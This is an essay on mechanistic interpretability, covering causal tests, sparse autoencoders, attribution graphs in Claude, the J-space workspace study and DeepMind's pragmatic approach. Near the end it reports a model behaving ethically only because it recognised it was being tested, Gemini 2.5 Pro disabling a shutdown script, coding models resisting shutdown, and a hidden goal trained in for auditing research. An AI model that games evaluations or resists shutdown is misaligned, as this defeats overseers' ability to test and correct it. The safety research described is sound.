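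Suppose a network adds three numbers. It might add the first two and then the third, or add the last two and then the first. Both algorithms give the right answer in normal use, so ordinary outputs can't distinguish them. To tell which one the network uses, a researcher runs it on 1, 2 and 4, and separately on 5, 3 and 2, then copies some of the activity from the second run into the first. If that activity represents the sum of the first two numbers, the answer should change from 7 to 12, because the network now adds 8 and 4. If it represents the sum of the last two, the answer should change to 6, because the network now adds 1 and 5.

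Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw a similar distinction between behavioural faithfulness, in which an explanation gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatory faithfulness, in which the intermediate steps also match. They argue that each network has a single ideal explanation for researchers to aim at.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues give reasons to doubt that reading every weight of a small neural network reveals its algorithm. They trained networks on simple logic functions and kept them small enough for a computer to check every candidate explanation. Some researchers find the part of the network that matters and then interpret it, while others propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. Neither approach led to a unique answer. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, one circuit could have several interpretations,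 and more than one algorithm could pass the same causal test.

A network that computes XOR with two hidden units shows how this can happen. The first unit, h₁, adds the inputs A and B, and the second, h₂, computes their AND. The output is h₁ − 2h₂.

| A | B | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

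One researcher could say that the network counts the 1s and subtracts 2 if both bits are 1. Another could point out that h₁ − h₂ is 1 whenever at least one input is 1, so the network computes "or", computes "and", and subtracts the second from the first. Both accounts pass the causal test, each with its own way of matching variables to activity, even though the network has only a handful of weights and all of them are known.

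A sceptic could fairly answer that these are two ways of writing down one algorithm, since the second account only rearranges the first and either could be used to predict or modify the network. This answer is less convincing when the accounts involve different parts of a network, because a researcher who wants to repair one step has to know which parts carry it out.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Denis Sutter and colleagues describe a more serious problem. The causal test depends on how the researcher translates the network's activity into the algorithm's variables. They prove, under fairly mild assumptions, that if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm can fit any network. As long as each input produces slightly different activity, a flexible enough translation can recognize the input and look up whatever value the algorithm requires. In their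 experiments, the algorithm for a task passed the test perfectly on language models that had random weights and could not do the task at all.

Researchers therefore have to restrict the translation, usually by allowing only weighted sums of activations. This restriction assumes something about how networks store information, which researchers can't confirm by reading the weights. They may miss a real algorithm if the restriction is too strict, as people did when they searched for waves in multiplication with the numbers in the usual order, and they will find algorithms that aren't there if it is too loose. As a precaution, they can apply the same procedure to an untrained network, where it should find no algorithm.

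Nguyen's reordering is quite safe by this standard because it comes from the mathematics of multiplication and Nguyen did not adjust it to fit the network, although it is not a simple weighted sum of the original numbers. A researcher who let a computer choose the order that made the waves look clearest would have much weaker evidence.

### Predicting the structure first

Another way to avoid reading too much into the weights is to predict what should be there before looking. Adam Shai and colleagues did this in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024). They trained transformers to predict the next symbol in sequences from a known random source. The source has hidden states that affect the next symbol, but an observer sees only the symbols. The best possible predictor tracks the probability of each hidden state and updates it after every symbol.

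Suppose someone keeps tossing one of two coins. Coin A lands heads 80% of the time and coin B 20%, and after each toss there is a 10% chance that they switch coins. An observer who starts out thinking both coins are equally likely and sees a head should assign a probability of 0.8 to its having been coin A. Allowing for a switch, the probability that the next toss will use coin A is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.74. If that toss is a tail, the probability that the following toss will use coin A falls to 0.43.

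With three hidden states, the observer's beliefs are three probabilities that add up to 1, so they can be plotted as a point in a triangle. For one of the sources that Shai and colleagues used, the theory predicts that all the possible beliefs together form a fractal. They found this fractal in the network's activity, using only weighted sums of the activity to convert it into points in the triangle. With another source, different beliefs can imply the same odds for the next symbol. The network's activity still distinguished between many of these beliefs, which tracking only the next symbol would not require.

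This is good evidence for the function-first view. Someone who didn't know what to look for would probably not notice a fractal among hundreds of activations, and a simple translation is unlikely to produce such a detailed pattern by accident. But Shai and colleagues knew the source exactly because they had written it, and nobody has such a description of English. They also showed what the network represents, but not which weights carry out each update. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* similarly aims to calculate, before training, the structure that a network will learn for permutations.

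### Planting the answer

Disputes like the one about cosets would be easier to resolve if researchers knew the right answer, as they do for the 6502. They can arrange this by putting the algorithm into the network themselves. Tracr, a tool built by David Lindner and colleagues (2023), translates a short human-written program into the weights of a transformer. An investigator can then apply an interpretability method to the transformer and compare the results with the program.

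Weights made in this way look unnatural, though, because most are zero and each part of the network has only one job. A method might therefore succeed on them and still fail on a trained network. Rohan Gupta, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues tried to fix this in *InterpBench* (2024) by training ordinary-looking networks while forcing particular parts to carry out particular steps of a chosen algorithm and preventing the other parts from affecting the answer. They tested several automatic methods for finding circuits on these networks, and some recovered the planted circuits much better than others.

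Testing methods on networks with planted algorithms makes it possible to reject bad methods, which was hard when researchers had to guess which algorithm a network used. But these methods only identify which parts of a network matter, not what each part does. People also devised the planted algorithms, so a benchmark built from them might never include anything like the way of adding that one network found on its own, which took Nanda weeks to understand.

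Planted networks would also suit a contest like the one suggested for unfamiliar chips, in which only half the teams know what the system does. The other teams would get anonymous inputs and outputs in random order. They could run the network on as many inputs as they liked, so they might work out the task themselves. On modular multiplication, they would probably have to work it out before they could make sense of the weights.

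## Whether large language models can be explained from their parts

Researchers who studied modular arithmetic knew what their networks were computing. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, has billions of weights and does many things that nobody listed in advance. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) applies Marr's three levels to these models. People know the hardware, the software that turns input into output, and the training objective, which is mainly to predict the next word or word fragment. But they can't work out from these which abilities a model will have.

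Researchers have tried two approaches. One is to split the network's activity into pieces, ask what each piece does, and then look at how the pieces combine. The other is to start with a role that something in the network might play, such as holding the intermediate result of a calculation, and search for whatever plays it. The choice between them is much like the earlier dispute about brains, except that researchers studying language models don't have to wait for more data.

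### Splitting activity into features

The obvious pieces are the network's units, but a single unit often responds to several things that seem unrelated. A common explanation is superposition, which means that the network represents more concepts than it has units and so spreads each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that researchers train to undo this. Let x be the list of activations at one point in the language model. The autoencoder turns x into a much longer list of feature strengths f, none of them negative and most of them zero. It then multiplies each feature's fixed direction by its strength and adds up the results to get x̂, an approximation of x. Training reduces

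L = Σ(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)² + λ Σ fⱼ

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on active features, weighted by λ. Researchers then read the texts in which a feature is active and give the feature a label, such as "Texas" or "rhymes with *habit*".

The penalty makes some error unavoidable. Suppose a single feature with a strength of 1 fully accounts for x, and λ is 0.2. The correct strength gives a total loss of 0.20. A strength of 0.9 gives 0.01 in error and 0.18 in penalty, or 0.19 in total, so training settles on 0.9, which is slightly too low.

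The sparsity penalty also affects which features the autoencoder finds. Suppose the language model represents "blue" and "square" as two directions at right angles, and a text about a blue square activates both with a strength of 1. Using two separate features incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing halfway between them gives the same reconstruction with a strength of √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ. If the autoencoder has room for another feature in its list and blue squares are common enough, training will tend to produce a "blue square" feature, even though the language model contains only "blue" and "square". A researcher would then find three concepts with a longer list but two with a shorter one.

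Hu and colleagues warn that individual features change when researchers retrain an autoencoder, which is another reason not to treat features as the network's transistors. A "blue square" feature may still help predict what the model will write, but two researchers with different autoencoders could draw different diagrams of the same computation. Reading the weights wouldn't show which diagram is right, just as it didn't show which algorithm was right when several fitted one small network.

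### Tracing the capital of Texas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, traced how features affect one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. They trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder, with 30 million features, to replace the model's ordinary units. The replacement doesn't reproduce the original exactly, so for each prompt they added error terms, which nobody can interpret, to make up the difference. They also copied the original model's attention patterns, which control how information moves between words, and held them fixed.

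With those patterns fixed, the researchers can split the input to each feature into contributions from earlier ones. This gives an attribution graph, whose nodes are features and whose arrows show how much one feature contributes to another. Suppose "say Austin" receives 3 from "Texas", 2 from "say a capital" and 1 directly from "Dallas". Its total input is 6, so removing "Texas" should cut it to 3. Real graphs are so large that researchers delete the weaker nodes and group similar ones by hand.

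One of their prompts was "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might have memorized a similar sentence, or found the state first and then its capital. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". A more direct path from Dallas to Austin was also active, so the model seemed to be doing both.

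A graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested its predictions on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. They then replaced the Texas features with California features, which they had found using a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate step, because the swap should not have changed the answer if the model had memorized the sentence. Some of the other agreement between graph and model is weaker evidence, because their method forced certain early effects to match.

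This route can also correct a mistaken guess. The model completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". In the graph, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began, although Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to choose the rhyme only when it reached the last word. Altering these features at the line break changed the final word, while the same alteration at other positions had no effect. A team that looked for rhyming features only at the end of the line might have found some there and not searched earlier positions.

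These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. They found features for planned rhymes in about half the poems they examined. In the other half, they could not tell whether the model had not planned or the replacement model had missed the planning. The examples prove that certain mechanisms exist in certain contexts, but they do not provide anything close to a netlist of the model.

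They also knew the geography. Someone who had never heard of Texas could have traced the arrows but would have had trouble seeing that they formed two steps of an argument.

### When the concept is already known

Neel Nanda's mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team says it learned little in the first six months about whether the autoencoders could make activations interpretable. The team had been trying to reduce the reconstruction error for a given number of active features, but nobody knew how small the error had to be. Larger autoencoders kept capturing concepts that smaller ones had left in the error, and the error showed no sign of disappearing.

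The researchers learned more when they used the features for practical tasks. They had predicted that a classifier built from a few interpretable features would work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary linear probe, which is a weighted sum of activations fit to labelled examples, such as true and false statements. The prediction was mostly wrong. One study found that features were better than probes for detecting personal information, but worse when the data were only in English. Features also did poorly when researchers used them to remove knowledge from a model.

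Nanda (2025) argues in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders are "actually pretty great" when researchers don't know what is going on and need ideas. Simpler tools, such as probes and steering vectors, do better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. Researchers make a steering vector by subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for a contrasting prompt, and can then add the vector to the model's activations or subtract it from them.

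This fits the weak form of the function-first view. A researcher who collects labelled examples of a concept has already decided which distinction matters, and has only one direction to find. An autoencoder has to cover everything the model represents, and its training gives that distinction no special weight. The researcher loses this advantage by picking the wrong concept, and can't fit a probe to a distinction they haven't thought of. The DeepMind team credits learned features with revealing, among other things, that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, and that they plan rhymes.

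Even an accurate probe leaves the explanation of a network incomplete. As Hu and colleagues stressed, a network may contain information it does not use, so a probe that detects lies perfectly might be relying on information that plays no part in producing them.

### Looking for a workspace

The second route has a stronger case where an ability depends on a pattern spread over much of the network, because the pattern might be unrecognizable once divided into millions of features. The most ambitious attempt so far is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, in which Gurnee and colleagues (2026) took a theory of human consciousness from neuroscience and looked for its counterpart in several Claude models.

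According to global workspace theory, many specialized processes in the brain work in parallel, and people are unaware of most of them. Information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity that many other processes can read from. A person can then report the information, deliberately hold it in mind and reason with it. Gurnee and colleagues asked whether some part of a language model's activity has these properties. They took no position on whether the models have experiences.

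They first looked for activity that the model could put into words. Let x be the activity at one layer, and y the activity at the final layer, either at the same word or a later one. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, uses the average effect of small changes in x on y:

J = average of ∂y/∂x

This average covers positions in 1,000 texts. Multiplying x by J, and then by the weights that normally convert the final layer into words, gives a score for every word in the model's vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are those that the activity tends to make the model say at some point.

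The averaging removes effects that depend on the context. Suppose that strengthening one pattern raises the score of "spider" by 3 in one text and by 1 in another. Its average effect is 2, so the lens will associate it with spiders. If another pattern raises the score by 2 in the first text and lowers it by 2 in the second, its average effect is zero, so the lens will miss it even though it changed the score in both texts.

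Gurnee and colleagues call the activity that the lens can express as a small set of words the J-space. They tested it for five properties of a workspace, usually by exchanging one word's pattern for another's and leaving the rest of the activity alone:

| What the theory implies | Example of a test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The contents can be reported | The model thinks of a sport, and researchers exchange "soccer" for "rugby" | It names rugby |
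| Instructions can change the contents | The model copies a sentence about a painting while concentrating on citrus fruits | "Orange" appears in the lens |
| Reasoning uses the contents | Researchers exchange "spider" for "ant" when asking how many legs the animal that spins webs has | The answer changes from 8 to 6 |
| Many processes can use the same contents | Researchers exchange "France" for "China" in questions about its capital, language and continent | The answers become those for China |
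| Routine processing does not need the contents | Researchers exchange "Spanish" for "French" after a Spanish passage | Asked for an author in that language, the model names Victor Hugo, but it still continues the passage in Spanish |

Gurnee and colleagues built the lens from effects on words, so the first result was expected. The others were not guaranteed. The researchers tested reasoning with 50 questions that had an unstated intermediate step, like the one about spiders. The exchange produced the predicted answer in 70% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5. The evidence that many processes read the same contents is weaker. Only 76 of 192 exchanges succeeded, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the exchange. Most failures involved concepts that were faint in the lens before the exchange.

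The researchers also tested whether the J-space matters more than other activity that represents the same concept. They recorded the model's activity for a concept without using the lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The inside part typically accounted for only 6% or 7% of the variation. But swapping that part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the outside part. An investigator who kept only the activity that varied most could easily have discarded the part that most affected the answer.

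### Counting without numbers

One of their experiments shows how the same information can play different roles. When a language model continues a text with lines of roughly equal length, it must track how many characters it has used. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model such a passage and found no numbers in the lens while it read, although it ended the next line in about the right place. When they asked how long a line was, numbers appeared and the model answered 46. They then swapped every number in the forties for the corresponding one in the sixties. The reported length changed to 65, but the same swap did not change where the model ended its lines.

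The researchers' third question asked for the first letter of the number. The model never had to write a number, but the lens contained even more numbers than before, and the exchange changed the answer from F to S. The pattern held across 11 passages. The model therefore seems to hold the count in one form for routine use and to produce another, which other processes can use, when a question requires it. The theory gave the researchers a reason to compare these cases. Someone who asked only whether the model represents line length would have answered yes in all three cases and missed the difference.

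The researchers also removed the ten strongest patterns at each position, across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. The heaviest version of this treatment reduced accuracy on the two-step questions to nearly zero, but the model could still judge whether a sentence was positive or negative and pick an answer out of a passage. It also did much better on math problems when it could write out its working, presumably because it no longer had to hold intermediate results internally.

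The account has large gaps. The lens has one pattern for each item in the model's vocabulary, so it splits "prompt injection" into two and may miss ideas that have no short name. It ranks words by score, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" can all appear near the top with no sign of how they are related. Some lists make no sense to the researchers, who also say they can't predict whether an arbitrary task will need the J-space. And the lens doesn't show which weights turn "spider" into "eight".

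The J-space also matches only part of the theory. The theory holds that the brain's workspace connects specialized processors through loops that send signals back and forth. A transformer has no such loops within a single pass, and Gurnee and colleagues did not find clearly separate processors. They claim that the J-space functions similarly to the workspace but shares only some of its structure.

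### Did the theory come first?

Global workspace theory existed long before the measurements. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* says that the neuronal version of the theory, developed by Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux, "inspired much of our work". But Gurnee and colleagues searched only for activity that the model could put into words, and then found, "rather surprisingly", that it had the other four properties. They did not fix all five in advance and test them together.

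Anthropic invited Dehaene and Naccache to comment on its report. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say that the report was still changing in May and June, partly in response to their questions. Revising a report in response to expert critics is sensible, but it makes it harder to separate what the theory predicted from what people fitted to it afterwards.

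Some of the findings didn't require the theory. Researchers already had the logit lens, a simpler tool that applies the final layer's conversion into words directly to earlier layers. Gurnee and colleagues say it captures much of the same structure, though less reliably. Other researchers had used it to find the unstated middle step in answering a question and change the answer. The Dallas experiment had done the same with features. The theory's main contribution was to connect these results and suggest looking for tasks in which the contents of the lens would make no difference.

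It also led to an unusual prediction about training. If a model reasons with the same patterns that it uses for possible future statements, training it to say something in one situation should affect its silent reasoning in another. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks, asked it to reflect on what it was doing, and trained it to give honest, principled reflections. They never trained its behaviour in the uninterrupted tasks. On a test in which the model had to summarize work that included a fabricated software bug, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the patterns for words such as "ethical" and "truth" from the trained model raised the score to 0.22, while removing them from the original model made no difference.

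In a second test, which used role-plays with hidden instructions to deceive, training cut the score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing the patterns raised it only to 0.23. So the J-space probably explains part of the improvement there. Even so, a prediction about the effects of an untried kind of training supports the workspace account better than another example of a word appearing where someone expected it.

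Outsiders have begun to try the method, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. Another group could provide a stronger check by starting from a rival theory of conscious access and seeing whether it predicts the same results. Without that comparison, nobody knows whether global workspace theory was especially useful or whether any reasonable theory of deliberate thought would have led to similar experiments.

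### The turn to measurable results

While Anthropic's researchers were extending their search for mechanisms, the DeepMind team was giving up on explaining a whole model. Nanda had already moved away from hoping for full reverse-engineering when the podcast host Rob Wiblin interviewed him in July 2025. That December, the team announced its new approach. It recommended that researchers start with a goal that matters for the safety of future AI, then choose a "proxy task" that they can measure on today's models and that would show progress towards the goal. It also recommended trying the simplest methods first.

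Part of the reason was disappointment with the whole field's progress, including the team's own. Superposition, the error left by autoencoders and the way models compensate for missing parts were all still problems. Models also now write long chains of reasoning, use software tools and act over many turns, so a complete account of one pass through the network would cover only a small step of what they do. A more hopeful reason was that recent models behave in ways that safety researchers had previously only imagined, so there is more to study.

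In the team's favourite example, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour, such as deception, on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the rate had fallen to 0%. But the model had become much better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic's researchers made a steering vector from two contrasting prompts, one of which described a test. When they subtracted the vector from the model's activity, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this vector, despite years of work on them.

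In another case, the DeepMind team explained a model's behavior without looking inside the network. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematical problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused, because it could not both finish the task and allow the shutdown. They added an instruction that shutdown took priority, and the model then always complied. Another group later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with this instruction, so the explanation may not apply to every model.

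These examples concern different goals from the modular-addition study's. The steering vector let researchers modify a model without knowing how it recognizes a test. The shutdown study explained a model's behavior, but in terms of instructions and priorities, as a person might explain a colleague's mistake. Neither case shows that reverse-engineering is impossible, and the DeepMind team doesn't claim it is. The team calls reverse-engineering one bet among several and says researchers should judge it by what it lets them do.

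### Two scoreboards

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post from May 2026, argues that this way of judging research will crowd out understanding. The post imagines two scoreboards, one for what researchers have learned about a model and one for how much they have improved some measure, such as the rate of deception. Pragmatic interpretability is supposed to keep both. But studying a network's internals is slow and expensive, and it has to compete with simpler methods that ignore the internals. The post argues that only projects that beat those methods will survive, whether or not the projects taught researchers anything.

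The post's example is the natural language autoencoder, a technique Anthropic published that month, which trains a model to translate activations into ordinary sentences. Its developers acknowledge that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to which part of the description, and that the translating model might describe something that isn't there. The post concludes that the technique may fail on both scoreboards, because it doesn't show how the network works and could mislead the people who monitor it.

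The post gives no evidence that promising projects have actually been dropped, so the crowding-out is a prediction. The DeepMind team had also anticipated part of the objection, arguing that a proxy task can test understanding directly, such as by asking researchers to predict what a change to the network will do. In one such exercise, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and others who did not know the goal tried to find it. This only partly answers the objection because, like Jain and Lichtman's definition of understanding a brain, it would count correct predictions as understanding even if nobody could explain them.

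Anthropic's practice is somewhere in between. According to the DeepMind team, Jack Lindsey's group follows its curiosity until it thinks it knows what is going on, and uses measurable tasks mainly as a check at the end. Lindsey finds them less helpful during the research.

People who continue the ambitious programme are betting that a general understanding of networks will prove useful in ways nobody can predict. The DeepMind team concedes that the most important discoveries may come from undirected research, and that its members disagree about how much of it to do. It recommends that researchers check after about two weeks whether an exploratory project has produced anything they can confirm on a task. Nanda's work on modular addition might have met that deadline, since he understood the algorithm after a week and a half. But the team now holds studies of toy networks to a higher standard,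 and it isn't obvious what practical task would have justified his.

The steering vector provides a better argument for continuing. The DeepMind team points out that the vector might have contained some tendency towards misbehaviour as well as the idea of being tested. If so, subtracting it could have caused the misaligned behaviour it seemed to reveal. The team doesn't think this happened. But the measured rate of 8% would be the same either way, so to rule it out, researchers have to know more about what the vector does.

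The team suspects that networks contain some clear structure, which mainly accounts for their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb, which also affects performance. The team is content to leave the tail unexplained, and Lillicrap and Kording would probably expect most of it to stay that way, since it reflects arbitrary facts in the training data. Accepting this gap is reasonable for most purposes, but riskier for anyone who wants to be sure that a model will never do a particular thing, because a rare failure might depend on one of those rules.

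### What would favour each route

Researchers on the first route could make their case by choosing a few hundred prompts at random before drawing any graphs. If two teams with separately trained autoencoders could explain the model's behavior on most of the prompts, and their graphs implied the same effects for new interventions, the features would look much more like real parts of the model. It would be especially persuasive if a graph revealed a mistake that the model makes on an unusual input nobody had thought to try. But if the share of satisfying explanations stayed near a quarter as the autoencoders grew, or if each team's graphs worked only with its own features, the decomposition would look more like a source of ideas than an account of the network.

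The second route requires predictions made before the search. Researchers could use global workspace theory to sort a long list of new tasks into those that need the J-space and those that don't, publish the list, and have another laboratory test it by removing the J-space from a different company's model. If most of the predictions were right, and a rival theory did worse, researchers would have used a role taken from neuroscience to learn something about the network that they could not easily have learned by studying its parts. If the predictions were no better than guesses based on how difficult each task looks, the workspace would be a convenient description of results they already had.

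Researchers could also compare the two approaches directly on the hidden-goal problem. In the earlier exercise, they received training data that included some of the suspicious documents, so a clever search could find the goal without explaining the model. A fairer version would withhold the data. Some teams would decompose the model's activity, some would test guesses about roles such as "what the model is trying to achieve", and others would only talk to the model and read its written reasoning. All the teams would then have to predict what the model would do in new situations and change the goal without damaging anything else. If the teams that only talked to the model did as well as the rest, studying its internals would have added little for this purpose, though it might still matter to someone who wanted to know how the model works.
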